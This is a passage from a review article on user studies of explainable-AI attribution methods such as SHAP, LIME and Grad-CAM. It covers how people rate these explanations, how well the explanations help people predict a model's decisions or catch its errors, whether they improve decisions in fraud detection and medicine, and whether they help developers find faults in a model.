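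Ratings also depend on presentation. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, a simpler attribution method, among medical students and the general public. Participants trusted Occlusion-1 more and felt they understood it better. When format was taken into account, the only remaining difference was between Occlusion-1 shown as text and SHAP shown as a chart. Poor ratings of SHAP may therefore reflect its bar charts rather than the method itself.

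Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-ARENA*, had a language model rate SHAP, LIME and three other methods on eight qualities, using a scale from 1 to 7. Its scores had a correlation of 0.69 with human ratings. Using a language model could make opinion surveys much cheaper, but they would still measure only opinion. One of the eight qualities is faithfulness, which neither a person nor a language model can judge reliably just by looking at a finished explanation.

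### Predicting what the model does

*Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods* (Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues, 2021) compared nine heatmap methods in three surveys of 24 questions, each with about 20 to 25 respondents. The respondents knew about machine learning but had never worked with XAI.

In the first survey, participants saw a photograph of an animal and four heatmaps, one for each of the network's top four classes. They had to pick the heatmap for the correct class, so random guesses would be right 25% of the time. In the second, they saw photographs that the network had misclassified and rated from 1 to 5 how well the heatmaps justified the error. In the third, they saw heatmaps for several photographs of the same kind of bird and rated how consistently the heatmaps highlighted the same parts.

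| Method | Picked the right heatmap | Heatmaps justify the error | Heatmaps are consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 43.9% | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| Saliency | 31.7% | 3.26 | 3.79 |
| FullGrad | 23.7% | 3.36 | 4.51 |
| Integrated Gradients | 22.2% | 3.11 | 3.82 |
| DeepLIFT | – | 3.13 | 3.36 |
| GradientSHAP | – | 3.38 | 3.90 |

A dash means Samuel and colleagues give no exact figure in the text. GradientSHAP is the SHAP estimator that extends Integrated Gradients, and FullGrad is a gradient method that also accounts for the network's constant terms.

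Grad-CAM ranked first in the first survey and last in the third. FullGrad ranked first for consistency but was no better than guessing for identifying the class. This may be because a method that outlines the bird regardless of the class looks very consistent but produces four nearly identical heatmaps for one photograph. The ratings in the second survey are too close together to rank the methods, since individual answers typically differed from the average by more than a point.

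Respondents in the first survey also did no better than guessing when identifying which class an Integrated Gradients heatmap was for. The heatmaps could still be faithful to the network, because it may have relied on textures or backgrounds that people don't associate with the animal.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) tested prediction more directly. Its 1,150 online participants learned to predict an image classifier's decisions over three training sessions of five examples each. Some saw heatmaps explaining the decisions during training, some saw none, and a third group saw heatmaps that marked eye-catching parts of the image but had no connection with the classifier. This third group predicted the decisions worse than people who had seen no heatmaps. A heatmap that merely looks sensible can therefore make people's predictions worse, which is a reason to worry about methods that partly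 copy the photograph.

### Spotting the model's errors

Labarta and colleagues tested whether an explanation helps people notice when a model is wrong. Their 139 participants, mostly from a university background, saw a photograph, its correct label and one explanation, but not the model's prediction. They had to say whether the prediction was right. It was right in half of the cases, so guessing would score 0.5.

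Each participant judged four photographs per method. Five of the methods produced heatmaps. The sixth simply gave the model's confidence in its top three classes, without naming them. The last two columns of the table show how often participants believed the model:

| Explanation | Average score | Believed the model when it was right | Believed the model when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 0.698 | 75% | 36% |
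| Grad-CAM | 0.603 | 78% | 58% |
| LRP | 0.583 | 75% | 58% |
| SHAP | 0.558 | 34% | 22% |
| LIME | 0.545 | 59% | 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.532 | 56% | 50% |

Confidence scores did significantly better than every heatmap method. The task favored them because low-confidence predictions are more often wrong, while a heatmap shows the location of the evidence but not its strength. Still, confidence scores take almost no extra computation, so a heatmap should at least beat them before anyone uses it to catch errors.

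The effect sizes imply a margin of error of about ±0.035 for each heatmap method, so the order of SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients could easily change in another sample. Labarta and colleagues report that all six scores are significantly above 0.5. For Integrated Gradients, this depends on using a one-sided test, which tests only for scores above chance and gave a p-value of 0.04. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, above the usual limit of 0.05.

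Participants who saw SHAP heatmaps caught 78% of the model's errors, but they also rejected two-thirds of its correct predictions. The study concludes from the first figure that SHAP helped people most to question the model. However, someone who rejected every prediction would catch all the errors without learning anything from the heatmaps. SHAP seems to have made people suspicious in general, perhaps because its heatmaps looked scattered, and only slightly better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones. Grad-CAM had the opposite effect and led people to believe more than half of the wrong predictions.

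### Deciding better

To find out whether an explanation improves decisions, researchers need to compare people who see the model's output and the explanation with people who see only the output. Suppose loan officers judge 70% of applications correctly on their own, 78% when they see the model's score, and 78% when they also see attributions. Researchers who compared only the first and last figures would wrongly credit the attributions with the eight-point gain that came from the score.

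*The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025) combines the results of earlier experiments on classification tasks. People performed better with AI support that included explanations, but the explanations were not the decisive cause. The type of explanation made almost no difference, but the effect varied with the studies' risk of bias. The journal version, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), draws on Haag's pool of 4,589 participants.

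*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* measured the effects of an AI's suggestions and its explanations separately, in an experiment with 86 intensive-care doctors. Each doctor prescribed doses of two drugs for 16 patients, sometimes with an AI suggestion and sometimes with a suggestion plus simple feature importances. The suggestion strongly influenced the doses, but the explanation added no further influence. How useful the doctors said they found the explanations did not correlate with how much the explanations changed their prescriptions, so a satisfaction survey would have been a poor guide to behaviour.

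The most detailed recent evidence on SHAP comes from fraud detection and other risk decisions. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases from five datasets. The study covered 3,735 case reviews and compared explanations from eight versions of the Shapley value with showing no explanation. The versions differed only in how they filled in missing features, and every chart had the same design.

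None of the eight versions significantly improved accuracy, but three raised reviewers' confidence. With these, the odds of a reviewer reporting a higher level of confidence were 49% to 58% greater than without an explanation. Shapley values with conditional draws had the largest effect. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Their results are consistent with that risk but don't prove it, because overall accuracy didn't fall.

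The experiment also doesn't rule out a modest benefit. If a reviewer gets 80% of cases right without help, the results are compatible with that reviewer getting anywhere from about 76% to 87% right with the most accurate version. The results apply to short tasks with tabular data, and people might learn to use the charts better over months of work.

Faithfulness benchmarks didn't predict which explanations people found clear. Shapley values with a baseline of zeros did best on a deletion test, yet reviewers rated them the most confusing of the eight methods. Explanations that concentrated credit on a few features were associated with lower confidence, although designers often assume short explanations are easier to use.

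*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyses two experiments in which people judged texts with AI assistance. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved decisions when the task was to detect deception. In the re-analysis, tasks differed greatly in how much an explanation could add to what people can already do. This makes sense because an attribution is calculated from a case that the person can usually see anyway, so it adds little if she already reads the case well.

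Doctors may also need help to turn attributions into medical reasons. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), clinicians accepted the AI's advice more readily with a clinical explanation than with SHAP alone or no explanation. However, a more persuasive explanation makes decisions worse when the advice is wrong.

### Explanations for developers

Defenders of attribution methods can reply that these experiments test the wrong people. A fraud analyst needs help with each case, but a developer looking for faults in the model can use a method whose explanations are often unhelpful. Looking at fifty heatmaps is worthwhile if one of them exposes a fault that affects thousands of predictions.

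The task that Labarta and colleagues used even penalises this kind of discovery. They give the example of a classifier that recognised a horse from a photographer's tag in the corner of the picture. A participant who saw the heatmap highlight the tag might reasonably conclude that the model had got the answer wrong. Because the prediction was correct, the experiment would count that conclusion as a mistake, even though a developer who noticed the tag would have learned something important about the model.

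Some direct evidence supports the defence. Ribeiro and others showed people a deliberately biased classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Significantly fewer of them trusted it after seeing LIME explanations that revealed the bias. Attributions have also pointed to real problems, such as a classifier's reliance on message headers in the same paper and the faults that Sundararajan and others used Integrated Gradients to find. But researchers publish their successes, and such cases don't show how often a developer looks at attributions and misses a fault.

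Technical knowledge also doesn't seem to make heatmaps much easier to read. In the helpfulness experiment, participants with machine learning experience did about as well as the others, and some of them said they found the judgements hard. They weren't looking for faults in a model they had built, so this is only indirect evidence against the defence.

A fair test would give developers models with known faults and compare how many faults they find with and without attributions. Achtibat and others ran a similar experiment with image classifiers. They trained one of two models to exploit the borders of images, and asked participants to use heatmaps from several methods, including SHAP and Grad-CAM, to judge whether this bias had affected a prediction. Such experiments are rare in health care. Of the 82 studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed, only three concerned improving a model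 and one concerned auditing a model.
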